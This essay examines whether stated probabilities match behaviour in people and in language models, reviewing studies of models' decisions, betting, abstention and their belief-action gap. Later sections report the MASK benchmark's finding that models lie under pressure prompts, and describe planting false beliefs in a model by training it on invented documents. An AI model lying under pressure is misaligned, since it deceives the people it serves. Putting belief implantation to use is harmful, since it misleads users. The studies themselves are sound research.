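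We can also measure how much knowing the model's decisions improves predictions. Someone who predicts 0.3 for every patient has an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Someone who also knows the decisions can predict 0.5 for the treated patients and 0.1 for the others, which gives an average of (0.25 + 0.09)/2 = 0.17, or 19% lower.

A model can pass this test with inaccurate probabilities. If it had said 0.6 for all 200 patients, and 30 in each group were ill, its stated probability would be twice the actual rate, but its decisions would not suggest that it had better information.

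In the monotonicity test, as a model's stated probability for a claim rises, its choices should move towards the actions that have better outcomes if the claim is true. For example, if the claim is that a patient is ill and the only options are to treat or not, the model should recommend treatment at least as often when it states a probability of 0.6 as when it states 0.2. With more actions, let d be how much better an action's outcome is when the patient is ill than when the patient is well, and let q(p) be how often the model chooses that action at a stated probability of p. The sum of q(p) × d over all the actions should never fall as p rises.

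Suppose a model can diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer, and that d is 1 for diagnosing, 0 for ruling out and 0.5 for deferring. At a stated probability of 0.2, it diagnoses 10% of patients and defers on 30%, so the sum of each action's frequency times its d is 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25. At 0.6, it diagnoses 50% and defers on 20%, and the sum rises to 0.6. The researchers don't have to know the model's preferences, because the model fails only if no set of values for d would make the sum keep rising with the stated probability.

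These conditions are all that anyone can check from stated probabilities and decisions without assuming what the model values. A model that passes both tests behaves exactly like some roughly rational agent whose credences are the stated probabilities, but the model's actual credences may differ. Suppose a model recommends treatment whenever its credence is above 0.4, but always reports half its credence. It would pass both tests, and it would look like an honest model that recommends treatment above 0.2 because it gives more weight to avoiding a missed disease.

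A model could also fail the sufficiency test even if its stated probabilities were sincere. Yamin and colleagues assume that how much the model values an action depends only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. But a model might favour treating older patients for some other reason. Since older patients are ill more often, its decisions would then carry information about who is ill beyond what its stated probabilities convey. Yamin and colleagues accept that no observation could separate this preference from a belief, and they choose to count it as belief. By contrast, Crane and Farkas suggested that the behaviour of Juliet, the biased professor, came from her preferences.

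### What the clinical cases showed

Yamin and colleagues tested four models: GPT-5 with a lot of reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They used 200 cases for each of four conditions. The heart disease and diabetes cases came from real records. The cases of fever and crying in children were simulated from networks of probabilities that a paediatrics expert had drawn up.

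All 16 combinations of model and condition failed the sufficiency test, but most failures were small. Knowing a model's decisions reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% or 6% for the other three models. Across the four models, the reduction was 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever. For Llama on diabetes, it was about 30%, larger than in the invented example.

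The models did better on the monotonicity test. In nine of the 16 combinations, choices clearly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. In six more, the results were compatible with choices never moving in the wrong direction. Only Llama's decisions about fever clearly failed the test.

A model could fail the sufficiency test simply because its stated probabilities are imprecise. Suppose its credences for a group of patients range from 0.2 to 0.4, but it reports 0.3 for all of them. Its decisions would reflect differences that the rounding had hidden, even though the model wasn't concealing anything.

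The probabilities a model states can also be inconsistent with each other. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probability that a share price would move by various amounts. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to one range of returns, 0.3833 to the range next to it and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The first two figures add up to 0.7833. Anyone who could bet at these odds could therefore buy bets on the two separate ranges, sell a bet on the combined range and make about 3 cents for each dollar of possible payout, whatever the share price did. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2% of the total stake for the most coherent model to 20% for the least, and irrelevant details in the question could multiply the profit by ten.

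Andrews and Sarkar note that they measure the models' responses, which may not correspond to true beliefs. But incoherent responses are still a problem for anyone who wants to decide whether to act by comparing them with a threshold. If an action is worth taking only when the probability is above 0.8, the model's probability for the combined range would justify it, but the sum of its probabilities for the separate ranges would not. Yamin and colleagues also found incoherence, and the models that did well on their decision tests weren't reliably more coherent.

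### One credence behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder deal with noisy reports by supposing that each case has one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, which each of the model's answers reflects imperfectly. They don't treat any single answer as the model's credence. If their assumption is right, we should be able to estimate z from some of the answers and predict the rest.

The study used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the medical cases, nine models considered whether a patient in an American health survey had chronic kidney disease. Other cases came from transcripts of AI models playing Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The rest described social science experiments, and the models had to predict which of two groups would score higher.

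For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked the model for 16 outputs, each in a separate conversation. Three were estimates of how likely the claim was: a numerical probability, a choice between five ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. For the other 12 decisions, the instructions specified the stakes. The model might be told that it should screen anyone whose probability of disease was at least 20%, that missing a case was four times as bad as screening someone unnecessarily, or that it could take a bet that won four points if the patient was ill and lost one if not.

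These three instructions all amount to the same threshold of 20%. In general, with a ratio of r to 1, the threshold is 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used four matched sets:

| Threshold | Cost of missing a case, relative to a false alarm | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 times | Win 2 or lose 1 |
| 20% | 4 times | Win 4 or lose 1 |
| 10% | 9 times | Win 9 or lose 1 |
| 5% | 19 times | Win 19 or lose 1 |

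Someone with a steady credence of 0.15 should act on all the instructions in the bottom two rows and none in the top two.

To connect z with the decisions, Smolin and Wilder used the formula

logit(probability of acting) = α + β × logit(z),

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, and β is greater than zero. The chance of acting therefore always rises with z. It reaches one half when logit(z) = −α/β, and that value of z is the threshold the model follows in practice. The larger β is, the more sharply the model switches from not acting to acting. They estimated α and β for each type of decision from one group of cases, then made predictions about cases they had set aside.

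For the most capable models, one hidden number predicted the answers well. Smolin and Wilder estimated it from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated it from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. When a model answered the same question differently in two cases, the prediction ranked the two cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

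The predictions also carried over to new settings. When Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to decisions about thresholds and costs in two of the domains and applied it to bets in the third, its predictions remained highly accurate for the best models.

Schwitzgebel objects that a single number can't describe someone like Juliet. When Smolin and Wilder gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one, the predictions were no better, so on these questions the models didn't behave like Juliet. But all 16 questions were written requests for a judgement about the same event, so the experiment didn't test anything like the difference between defending equality and grading an essay.

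For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. For weaker models, the share was much lower. The share is measured relative to guessing. Suppose that predictions based on all the other answers put cases in the right order 90% of the time, and predictions based only on the stated probability do so 87% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time, so the share is 37/40, or about 93%.

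### Different thresholds for the same decision

Weaker models often responded differently to instructions that should have had the same effect. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold. Such a model might recommend screening a patient when told to screen at 20%, but turn down the equivalent bet. These differences largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder present in detail.

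A model with this mismatch may still have a credence. If z predicts both decisions, with a different threshold for each, the model ranks the cases consistently by how likely they are but doesn't reliably translate that ranking into probabilities. Smolin and Wilder don't say whether the reluctance to bet is irrational, since it could reflect risk aversion. A person who thinks an event is 60% likely may also refuse a two-to-one bet on it because they dislike betting.

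The strongest models therefore come close to the steady-credence pattern expected of a consistent shopkeeper. This result calls for some caution because every prompt told the model to give its reasoning before its answer. A model deciding whether a patient's risk is at least 20% can write down an estimate, compare it with 20% and answer accordingly. Doing this well takes reliable forecasting and arithmetic, but it is much easier than acting consistently when nobody has mentioned a probability. Only one of the 13 decisions came without explicit stakes. Smolin and Wilder also say that researchers should look beyond single decisions of this type.

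They also examined how much a credence depends on the model and how much on the particular conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Probabilities stated after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions made after another, but usually less well than probabilities stated after the same piece. The models were a little like Graham's survey respondents, who gave a different answer when something different came to mind.

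### Models that bet against their own forecasts

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much less consistency. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several smaller ones, starting with a bet on a fair coin. The market put the chance of heads at 25%, so a $1 bet on heads would return $4 if it won, or $2 on average. A model told to maximise its expected winnings should therefore have bet its full $100 on heads. GPT-4o and both Gemini models did so, and only Gemma 2 9B ever bet on tails.

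The models did worse when they had to supply the probabilities themselves. Pal and colleagues asked them for the probabilities of events on the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's odds and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet on it if the market's odds imply 50%. Each model bet in line with its own forecasts at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against theirs more often than not.

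The market's odds are themselves evidence, which complicates this result. A model that forecasts 0.7 and then learns that the market's odds imply 0.2 might sensibly lower its credence. If it lowers it to 0.5, it should still bet on the event, but if it lowers it to 0.2, it has no reason to prefer either side and its choice could be arbitrary. Learning from the market could therefore explain many apparently inconsistent bets. However, the models mostly chose the same side again when Pal and colleagues changed the instructions about risk, so their choices weren't random. Something other than the stated forecast probably determined which side they took.

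In another experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that always gave the correct answer. In most cases they searched more often when they were less confident, as they should have, but the relationship was only moderate, and for some models and measures of confidence there was hardly any. Similarly, when a user told a model that its answer was wrong, the model was somewhat more likely to stand by the answer if it was confident in it, but the models also gave up some answers they were confident in and defended some they were unsure of.

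A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it calls 80% likely are right 80% of the time. Pal and colleagues found that better calibrated models were hardly more consistent in their actions, with an average correlation of 0.17. Consistency correlated more strongly with task performance, at 0.51. The weak link with calibration makes sense because calibration measures how well a model's stated probabilities match the world, not whether the model acts on them, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could decide its bets by tossing a coin.

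Pal and colleagues think two explanations are probably both partly right. One is that the ways of measuring confidence miss whatever guides the model's decisions. The other is that the model has no fixed confidence and produces a new estimate for each task. Different measurements of confidence did give different results, and counting a model's repeated answers predicted its actions better than asking it for a number did.

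The use of newer models may explain some of the contrast with Smolin and Wilder, who found that more generally capable models are more consistent. But capability isn't the only factor, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. The experiments also differed in that Smolin and Wilder gave a model the same facts when asking for a probability and for a decision, while Pal and colleagues added the market's odds only at the betting stage.

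A smaller study suggests that a model's stakes can be informative even if they don't match its stated forecasts. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) gave three models an imaginary currency to bet on whether six other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly. The three betting models won 74% of bets of 1,000 coins or less, and 168 of the 170 bets of at least 40,000. The stakes clearly reflected something like confidence, but Todasco didn't also ask for probabilities, so we can't tell whether the models would have stated that confidence accurately.

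### Whether confidence causes the behaviour

The evidence so far is only about prediction. Keeling and Street attribute to scientists the view that a credence should also help to cause behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) looked for a causal effect of confidence on whether a model answers a question or abstains.

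In one study, researchers first asked GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers and measured its confidence by the probability it gave to its chosen answer, adjusted for calibration. They then asked the same questions in new conversations but let the model abstain. It abstained on 57% of them, mostly those on which it had been less confident. Confidence predicted abstaining about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or any other feature they measured.

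GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. If this was its threshold for answering, the model behaved as if a wrong answer was more than three times as bad as a right answer was good. That fits its instructions, which included the statement that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They compared its activity on questions where it was more and less confident, then used the difference to push its activity towards high or low confidence while it answered new questions. The model abstained 28% of the time without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7% with the strongest push towards high confidence. They attributed 67% of this effect to a change in confidence and 26% to a change in how the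 model used its confidence to decide whether to abstain.

This is good evidence that something inside the model controls whether it abstains, but it is less clear that this is confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence by how much more probability the model gave to its best answer than to abstaining, so the activity they changed might represent an inclination to abstain. The 67% figure has a similar problem. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so moving probability from "abstain" to an answer is almost the same as making it abstain less. The first experiment avoids this problem because the researchers measured GPT-4o's confidence before giving it the option to abstain.

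Kumaran and colleagues also asked models to rate their confidence in words, from "no chance" to "almost certain". These ratings were worse than the calculated probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models they analysed, the ratings helped to predict abstaining even after they controlled for the calculated probabilities. The two measures correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers conclude that each captures part of a richer internal state. If so, Keeling and Street were right to doubt that either measure simply is the model's credence, but a model's own report can contain information about its behaviour that its output probabilities don't.

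Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, but this worked less well than it did for Smolin and Wilder's strongest models. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. With a confidence of 80%, it should have answered whenever the threshold was below 80%, yet it was already as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only 46%. An observer who knew the instructions and saw it abstain would have seriously underestimated its confidence.

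### Separating uncertainty from the belief-action gap

An agent can choose badly because it knows too little or because it uses what it knows poorly. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the losses from these two causes. The shopkeeper can illustrate their method. He has a credence of 0.3 in a flood that would destroy £10,000 of stock, and he can clear the shop for £4,000.

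If she could find out for certain whether the river would flood, she would clear the shop only when it was going to. Her expected loss would be 0.3 × £4,000 = £1,200. Without that knowledge, her best choice is to leave the stock, with an expected loss of £3,000. The extra £1,800 is the cost of her uncertainty, and she can't avoid it by choosing more sensibly. If she clears the shop anyway, she loses £4,000, which is £1,000 more than her best choice would cost. That £1,000 is her belief-action gap. In symbols,

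Δ = R + I,

where Δ is the total expected loss compared with choosing under perfect knowledge (here £2,800), R is the belief-action gap (£1,000) and I is the value of perfect information (£1,800). If she leaves the stock where it is, R is zero, but I is still £1,800.

Okcu and colleagues applied this to gpt-oss-20b, a small model that reasons in writing before it acts. The model had to move through a grid of squares, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers analysed 3,194 moves from 200 attempts. They trained simple programs called probes to estimate, from the model's internal activity, what it believed about its position, the key and the door. They estimated its values by working out which values for the squares would best explain its moves. They did both analyses first for moves they forced the model to make without reasoning, and then for moves it made after reasoning.

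The table gives average losses in the units of the estimated values. The held-out moves come from 762 steps in situations that the researchers hadn't used to train the probes.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All moves: total loss (Δ) | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| All moves: belief-action gap (R) | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| All moves: value of information (I) | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Held-out moves: total loss (Δ) | 0.700 | 0.670 |
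| Held-out moves: belief-action gap (R) | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Held-out moves: value of information (I) | 0.384 | 0.472 |

Across all moves, the belief-action gap fell by 43% after reasoning, but the total loss fell by only 15% because the loss from uncertainty rose. On the held-out moves, the gap fell by 37% and the total loss by 4%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make a model's actions fit its beliefs better without making those beliefs more precise.

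The gap may not have shrunk this much. The model was given the whole grid, including its own position, at every step, so the uncertainty in the calculation comes largely from the probes' estimates of the model's beliefs, and the probes became less accurate after reasoning. On held-out moves, they identified the model's exact square 35% of the time before reasoning and only 13% afterwards. A vague estimate of a belief can make almost any action look reasonable. Suppose a probe gives equal probability to two squares, and moving left is best from one while moving right is equally good from the other. Both moves then have the same expected value, so the calculated gap is zero whichever the model chooses, even if the model represents its position exactly.

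The estimated values were also poor predictors of the model's behaviour. On held-out moves, they correctly predicted which of four directions the model would choose 29% of the time before it reasoned, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing, and 45% afterwards. If the estimates are wrong, a sensible move can look like a mistake. The gap may therefore have fallen partly because the researchers estimated the model's values better after it had reasoned.

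Other results from the same model don't depend on this calculation. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and still tried to move that way. No level of credence would explain this, because the move couldn't achieve anything if the report was true. But the model made the reports and the moves in separate conversations, so it may not have worked out that there was a wall when it chose its move.

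Changes in the model's reports also rarely explained changes in the move it favoured. Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at many points to see which move it favoured. The favoured move changed in 682 cases, but the accuracy of its reports about the grid changed in only 14 of them. Its written reasoning had a much stronger influence on its choice. When they inserted a sentence saying that its second choice was correct, it usually switched, even in most cases where it had given the move it originally made a probability of 95% or more. Changing its internal activity had little effect, unlike in the experiment on abstaining. Researchers may therefore be able to read information from a model's activity that they can't use to control its behaviour.

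Okcu and colleagues tested only one small model on one 9 × 9 grid. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that larger models would act more consistently, so the gap in gpt-oss-20b is a poor estimate of theirs. Every move on the grid also had a predictable result, so the model had no reason to be unsure of anything. The weak-belief explanation is about decisions like the shopkeeper's, in which the best available credence is about 0.3. To test whether a model acts sensibly in that situation, researchers would need to hide part of the grid, so that even a perfect reasoner would have to guess what was behind the door.

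## How to judge a stated belief from behaviour

A man says that the tap water in his town contains dangerous amounts of lead, but he drinks it every day. He may be only 20% sure about the lead, or he may be certain of it without realising that a filter would help. He may be voicing a grievance against the council without ever having considered whether the claim is true, or he may be lying. All four explanations fit what he does now, so choosing between them requires seeing what he does when something changes.

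She first needs to know how he sees the decision, because his not using a filter puts an upper limit on his confidence in the belief only if he thinks filters work. She also needs a measure of that confidence that doesn't depend on the filter, such as his choices between prize tickets.

| Change | Moderate credence | Firm belief that does not reach action | Non-belief attitude | Insincere report |
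|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters become cheaper | He buys one once it costs less than his credence times the harm it would prevent | Little change, unless the offer shows him what a filter is for | Little change, unless using a filter shows which side he is on | No change, unless he needs a filter to keep up the act |
| The stakes rise because he has a baby | He acts once the threshold falls below his credence | Little change, unless the baby makes him think about the water | He may complain more, but he gives the baby tap water | No change in what the family drinks |
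| Someone reminds him of the lead | Little change | He acts, especially if the reminder tells him what to do | He acts only where the grievance matters, such as at a public meeting | He repeats the claim |
| A laboratory tests the water | His confidence follows the result, and he changes what he does if it crosses the threshold | His confidence follows the result if he trusts the laboratory, but he may still not act | Little change | He says whatever suits him |

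These changes can have side effects. A leaflet about cheap filters also reminds people of the lead, and if the council gives filters away, residents may suspect that something really is wrong with the water. An observer studying a whole town could send some households a discount, some a reminder, some both and some neither, and check, as with the leaflets about flood barriers, whether the offers had changed anyone's confidence.

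### A worked example

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 0.4 that the man has moderate credence, 0.3 that he has a firm belief that doesn't guide his actions, and 0.3 that his attitude isn't belief. The observer leaves out lying because the man says the same things to his wife in private. The council then delivers a free filter jug, which he only has to fill. A month later, it is still in its box.

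She estimates how likely he is to leave the jug unused under each explanation. If he is moderately confident that there is lead, filling a jug is worth the trouble, so she puts the probability at only 0.1. If he is convinced but has never connected the lead with what he drinks, the jug may or may not prompt him to do so, and she puts it at 0.5. If he has never treated the lead as a question of fact, he has little reason to open the box, and she puts it at 0.8.

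| Explanation | Prior | Probability of leaving the jug in its box | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate credence | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Firm belief that does not reach action | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Non-belief attitude | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

By Bayes' rule, each posterior is the fourth-column figure divided by that column's total, 0.43. Moderate credence has gone from the most likely explanation to the least likely.

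His daughter then tells him that the jug removes lead and that he should fill it every morning, and he does. The probability that he would do this is, say, 0.6 if he firmly believes there is lead and 0.1 if his attitude isn't belief. It is also 0.6 if he has moderate credence, because then he had probably just forgotten about the jug. The posteriors are now 0.17 for moderate credence, 0.65 for firm belief and 0.17 for a non-belief attitude.

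All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 0.1. Perhaps filtered water spoils his tea, or he hates accepting anything from the council. Using the jug would then be more than a slight inconvenience, and the probability of his leaving it in its box might be 0.4 even if he has moderate credence. The first set of posteriors would become 0.29, 0.27 and 0.44, which are too close to settle much. Judging a stated belief from behaviour therefore mostly involves checking how much of a burden the action is for the person.

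### Do people who warn of AI catastrophe act on it?

One real dispute is about people who say that AI may well destroy humanity. The psychologist Paul Bloom met a computer science professor who had told a festival audience that there was a 99% chance of this within about ten years. Bloom asked him whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education. The professor avoided the questions, and Bloom suspected that the professor's views had no effect on how he lived. *You can't really bet on doom*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, quotes Bloom's account and replies to it. It also says that the economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen often challenge such people to back their claims with money.

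Bloom never found out what the professor did with his money. Business Insider asked six AI safety experts about theirs. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* and the Greek newspaper Ημέρα's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026) summarise their answers.

| Expert | Estimate | Retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Saves |
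| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Still plans for it |
| David Krueger, Evitable | Over 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Has stopped contributing |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more |
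| Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind | Catastrophe on the scale of Covid quite likely within five years without precautions; extinction possible | Has changed nothing |

Saving for retirement is worthwhile if s × g > 1, where s is the chance of living to spend the money and g is how many times as much a pound saved is worth to you in retirement as a pound spent now. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction before then should save if g is above 2, and someone who sees a 15% chance should save if g is above about 1.2. An investment that grows by 4% a year after inflation doubles in 18 years, and a pound is worth more to a person who no longer has a salary, so g could easily be above 2. Gleave also has a reason to save more than other people, since he thinks AI may eliminate jobs.

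Yampolskiy's case looks harder. Ημέρα reports his reason, which is that a 99.9% risk still leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, in which case he would rather not be poor. This isn't enough by itself, because if his chance of reaching retirement were 0.1%, a saved pound would have to be worth 1,000 times as much as a spent one. But his estimate covers a century. If the risk were the same every year, he would have a 25% chance of surviving the next 20 years, so g would only have to be above 4. His estimate also assumes that humanity doesn't change course, so his overall estimate of the risk may be lower.

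Heavy saving for retirement would be harder to reconcile with the professor's figure. If there is a 99% chance of extinction within ten years, money for a retirement after that would have to be worth 100 times as much then as now to justify saving it.

Still, a pension is a poor test of whether someone takes the danger seriously, because giving it up does nothing to prevent the catastrophe. *You can't really bet on doom* finds similar problems with betting. Someone who bets that share prices will collapse may be right about the disaster but wrong about the year, and lose the money before it happens. If the disaster does come, the winnings may be worthless.

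Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided the second problem by agreeing that the pessimist would be paid first. Yudkowsky received $100 and must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity survives until 2030, 13 years later. The bet shows less about his confidence than these terms suggest, because he doesn't have to think extinction more likely than not to accept them. If he earned 5% a year after inflation on the $100, it would grow to about $189, so the bet is worth taking at any credence in extinction above about 0.06.

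Trying to prevent the catastrophe is a better test, and several of the six do this for a living. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* quotes Soares as saying, "I do everything I can to stop this eventuality." Krueger says he has given up enormous financial incentives, and he has chosen not to have children. But some of these choices may have other reasons. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*, Soares stopped saving when he left Google for full-time research on AI alignment, so a change in salary might have played a part. The six are also unusual, because journalists are most likely to interview people who have built careers on the issue.

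IBTimes UK also mentions a survey in which 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or severe disempowerment. Most people with such estimates don't work on preventing these outcomes, but they may still be sincere. Like the selfish voter, someone who counts only her own losses has little reason to give up time or money, however confident she is, because one person's efforts are so unlikely to avert the catastrophe.

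*You can't really bet on doom* gives most weight to the social consequences of acting on the belief. Society offers a clear plan for a normal life but not for a doomed one, and people who live strangely lose credibility with those they hope to persuade. This is a good explanation for not building a bunker, but a less convincing one for paying into a pension, because hardly anyone else sees those contributions.

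The essay also says that people who know they will soon die change their non-medical spending surprisingly little. If so, unchanged saving is weak evidence that someone is only pretending to expect a catastrophe. Suppose 70% of people who sincerely expected one would keep saving as before, and 90% of people who were pretending would do the same. An observer who thought there was a 20% chance that someone was pretending should raise that estimate to only about 24% on learning that the person still saves as before.

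The stated numbers may not be firm. IBTimes UK reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calls his own estimate of 10% to 20% a gut feeling. A critic should therefore ask for the number again a few weeks later before treating it as a settled credence. A change over a longer period may be reasonable. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how much AI systems improved within a year at working alone, hacking and speeding up AI research.

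The charge therefore has some force against a person who is 99% sure of extinction within ten years and saves heavily for the 2050s, but little against someone who puts the chance at 10%, or even 50%. *You can't really bet on doom* recommends betting on events that should come before any catastrophe, while money is still useful. A professor who expects extinction within ten years presumably expects AI to reach particular abilities within three. If he refused to bet on those abilities at good odds, his refusal would be better evidence against him than his pension, though it would reflect his confidence in AI progress rather than in extinction.

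### What to do about it

Suppose the town's water is safe and the council wants people to stop worrying. Publishing test results should reassure residents with moderate credence and convinced residents who trust the laboratory. Ichino and Räikkä argue in *Non-Doxastic Conspiracy Theories* that such debunking fails when people support a theory without believing it, because there is no belief to correct.

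They describe two ways this can happen. A woman who has lost her job may want to think the authorities are untrustworthy, because then her troubles aren't her fault. She hopes theories about their wrongdoing are true, mistakes this hope for belief, and moves to another theory when someone refutes the current one. Other people pass on a theory to support the group behind it, as a campaigner against plastic might share newsletters without understanding the chemistry.

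The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule suggested that governments should infiltrate extremist groups to plant doubts about their conspiracy theories. Other researchers hope to weaken such theories by teaching people to reason better. Ichino and Räikkä expect neither approach to work on people who only hope a theory is true or want to show support for it. They suggest making institutions more transparent and accountable to give people more reason to trust them.

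Part of Ichino and Räikkä's evidence is that some people endorse conspiracy theories that contradict each other. Hope can explain this, since a person can hope that at least one of several theories is true. But moderate credence can explain it too, because someone can consistently give a credence of 0.3 to each of two incompatible stories about how Princess Diana died. Ichino and Räikkä also cite Lee Basham's criticism that the researchers behind this finding mistook strong suspicions for settled beliefs.

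Moderate credence can also explain why people move from one theory to the next. Suppose a woman gives a credence of 0.2 to each of five independent theories about government wrongdoing. Her credence that at least one is true is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. If the council refutes one of them, that credence falls only to 0.59. She has responded correctly to the evidence, but she still thinks the government is probably hiding something.

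Ichino and Räikkä point out that their account is testable because it predicts that debunking will fail. But debunking also fails with a firm believer who distrusts the debunker. A better test is to ask people afterwards how likely they think the theory is. Someone who accepts that it is false but keeps sharing it was probably showing support. A firm believer would still say it is true. Hope is harder to identify, but it should end once the person accepts that the theory can't be true.

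### When a language model's answer is a lie

A researcher has to know what a model believes before calling its false answer a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. Each of its 1,500 examples is built around a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. In one conversation, a "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by having it write a press statement. In others, the researchers ask about the same fact three times in a neutral way, and they add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts.

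Another model identifies the answer each response commits to. If the neutral answers disagree, Ren and colleagues record that the tested model has no belief and don't count its answer under pressure as a lie. By this measure, ten leading models of early 2025 lied in 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2) of cases.

If researchers ask the neutral question only once, low confidence could easily look like dishonesty. Suppose a model is unsure about the poverty rate and answers yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time, whoever asks. One neutral answer and one answer under pressure would then differ in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of cases, even though the pressure had no effect. If researchers ask the neutral question five times, all five answers agree only 9% of the time (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵), and the answer under pressure contradicts them in about 4% of all cases. Counting only these contradictions therefore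 removes most of the false accusations.

Checking for consistent answers works less well if an unsure model always gives its best guess. A model with a credence of 0.6 might answer yes to all five questions and appear to have a definite belief. If something in the pressure prompt then lowered its credence to 0.45, it would say no, and the benchmark would record a lie. Ren and colleagues try to prevent this by excluding prompts that mention "new evidence" or otherwise give the model a reason to change its mind. Also asking the model for a probability would help identify the remaining cases.

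The check also affects comparisons between models. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tended to be less honest, with a correlation of about −0.6. But larger models also gave consistent answers more often. Under this definition, a model without a consistent belief can't lie, so fewer of the smaller models' answers could count as lies. This may explain part of the difference in honesty.

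Many pressure prompts give the model a role to play, so it can be unclear whose belief matters. Smolin and Wilder list several candidates, including the underlying model, the model in a particular conversation, and the model while it plays a character. An answer might contradict the model's answers in neutral conversations but fit its character. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by asking GPT-4o a follow-up question meant to take it out of its role. Its reports of whether it had lied agreed with the benchmark 84% of the time.

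### How deeply and how confidently

People can be very sure of something without holding it deeply. The survey respondents who were certain of an answer, for example, were much less sure when asked again. People can also hold a modest credence deeply. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 0.3 may use that figure in all her plans and defend it against every objection.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply language models hold beliefs by giving them false ones. For example, they tried to convince Llama 3.3 70B that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. One method was to state this in the prompt. Another was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if this were true.

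They then tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating how much a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. They also challenged the claim, for example by having a second model argue against it over four turns. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt used it in many tasks but often abandoned it in the debate. Models trained on the claim usually kept it, unless it was blatantly false. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an attempt to combine the two methods by training a model to accept whatever facts appear in a marked part of its prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the belief was weaker under repeated push-back than one produced by training on a single fact.

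Slocum and colleagues measured depth of belief by counting how often a model's answers fitted the false claim. They did not measure how likely the model said the claim was, so low confidence could explain some of the apparent shallowness. One model learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law (the real law is an inverse square). It used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a passage that stated it.

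The model could infer from the request that something in the passage was wrong. Suppose the passage contained ten independent claims, and the model had a credence of 0.9 in the inverse cube law and 0.99 in each of the other nine. If it learned that exactly one claim was false, its probability that the false claim was the law would be 0.55. A model that was 90% sure of the law should therefore name it as the most likely mistake. To separate depth from confidence, researchers could ask the model for a probability before and after each challenge, and see whether it fell by more than the challenge justified.

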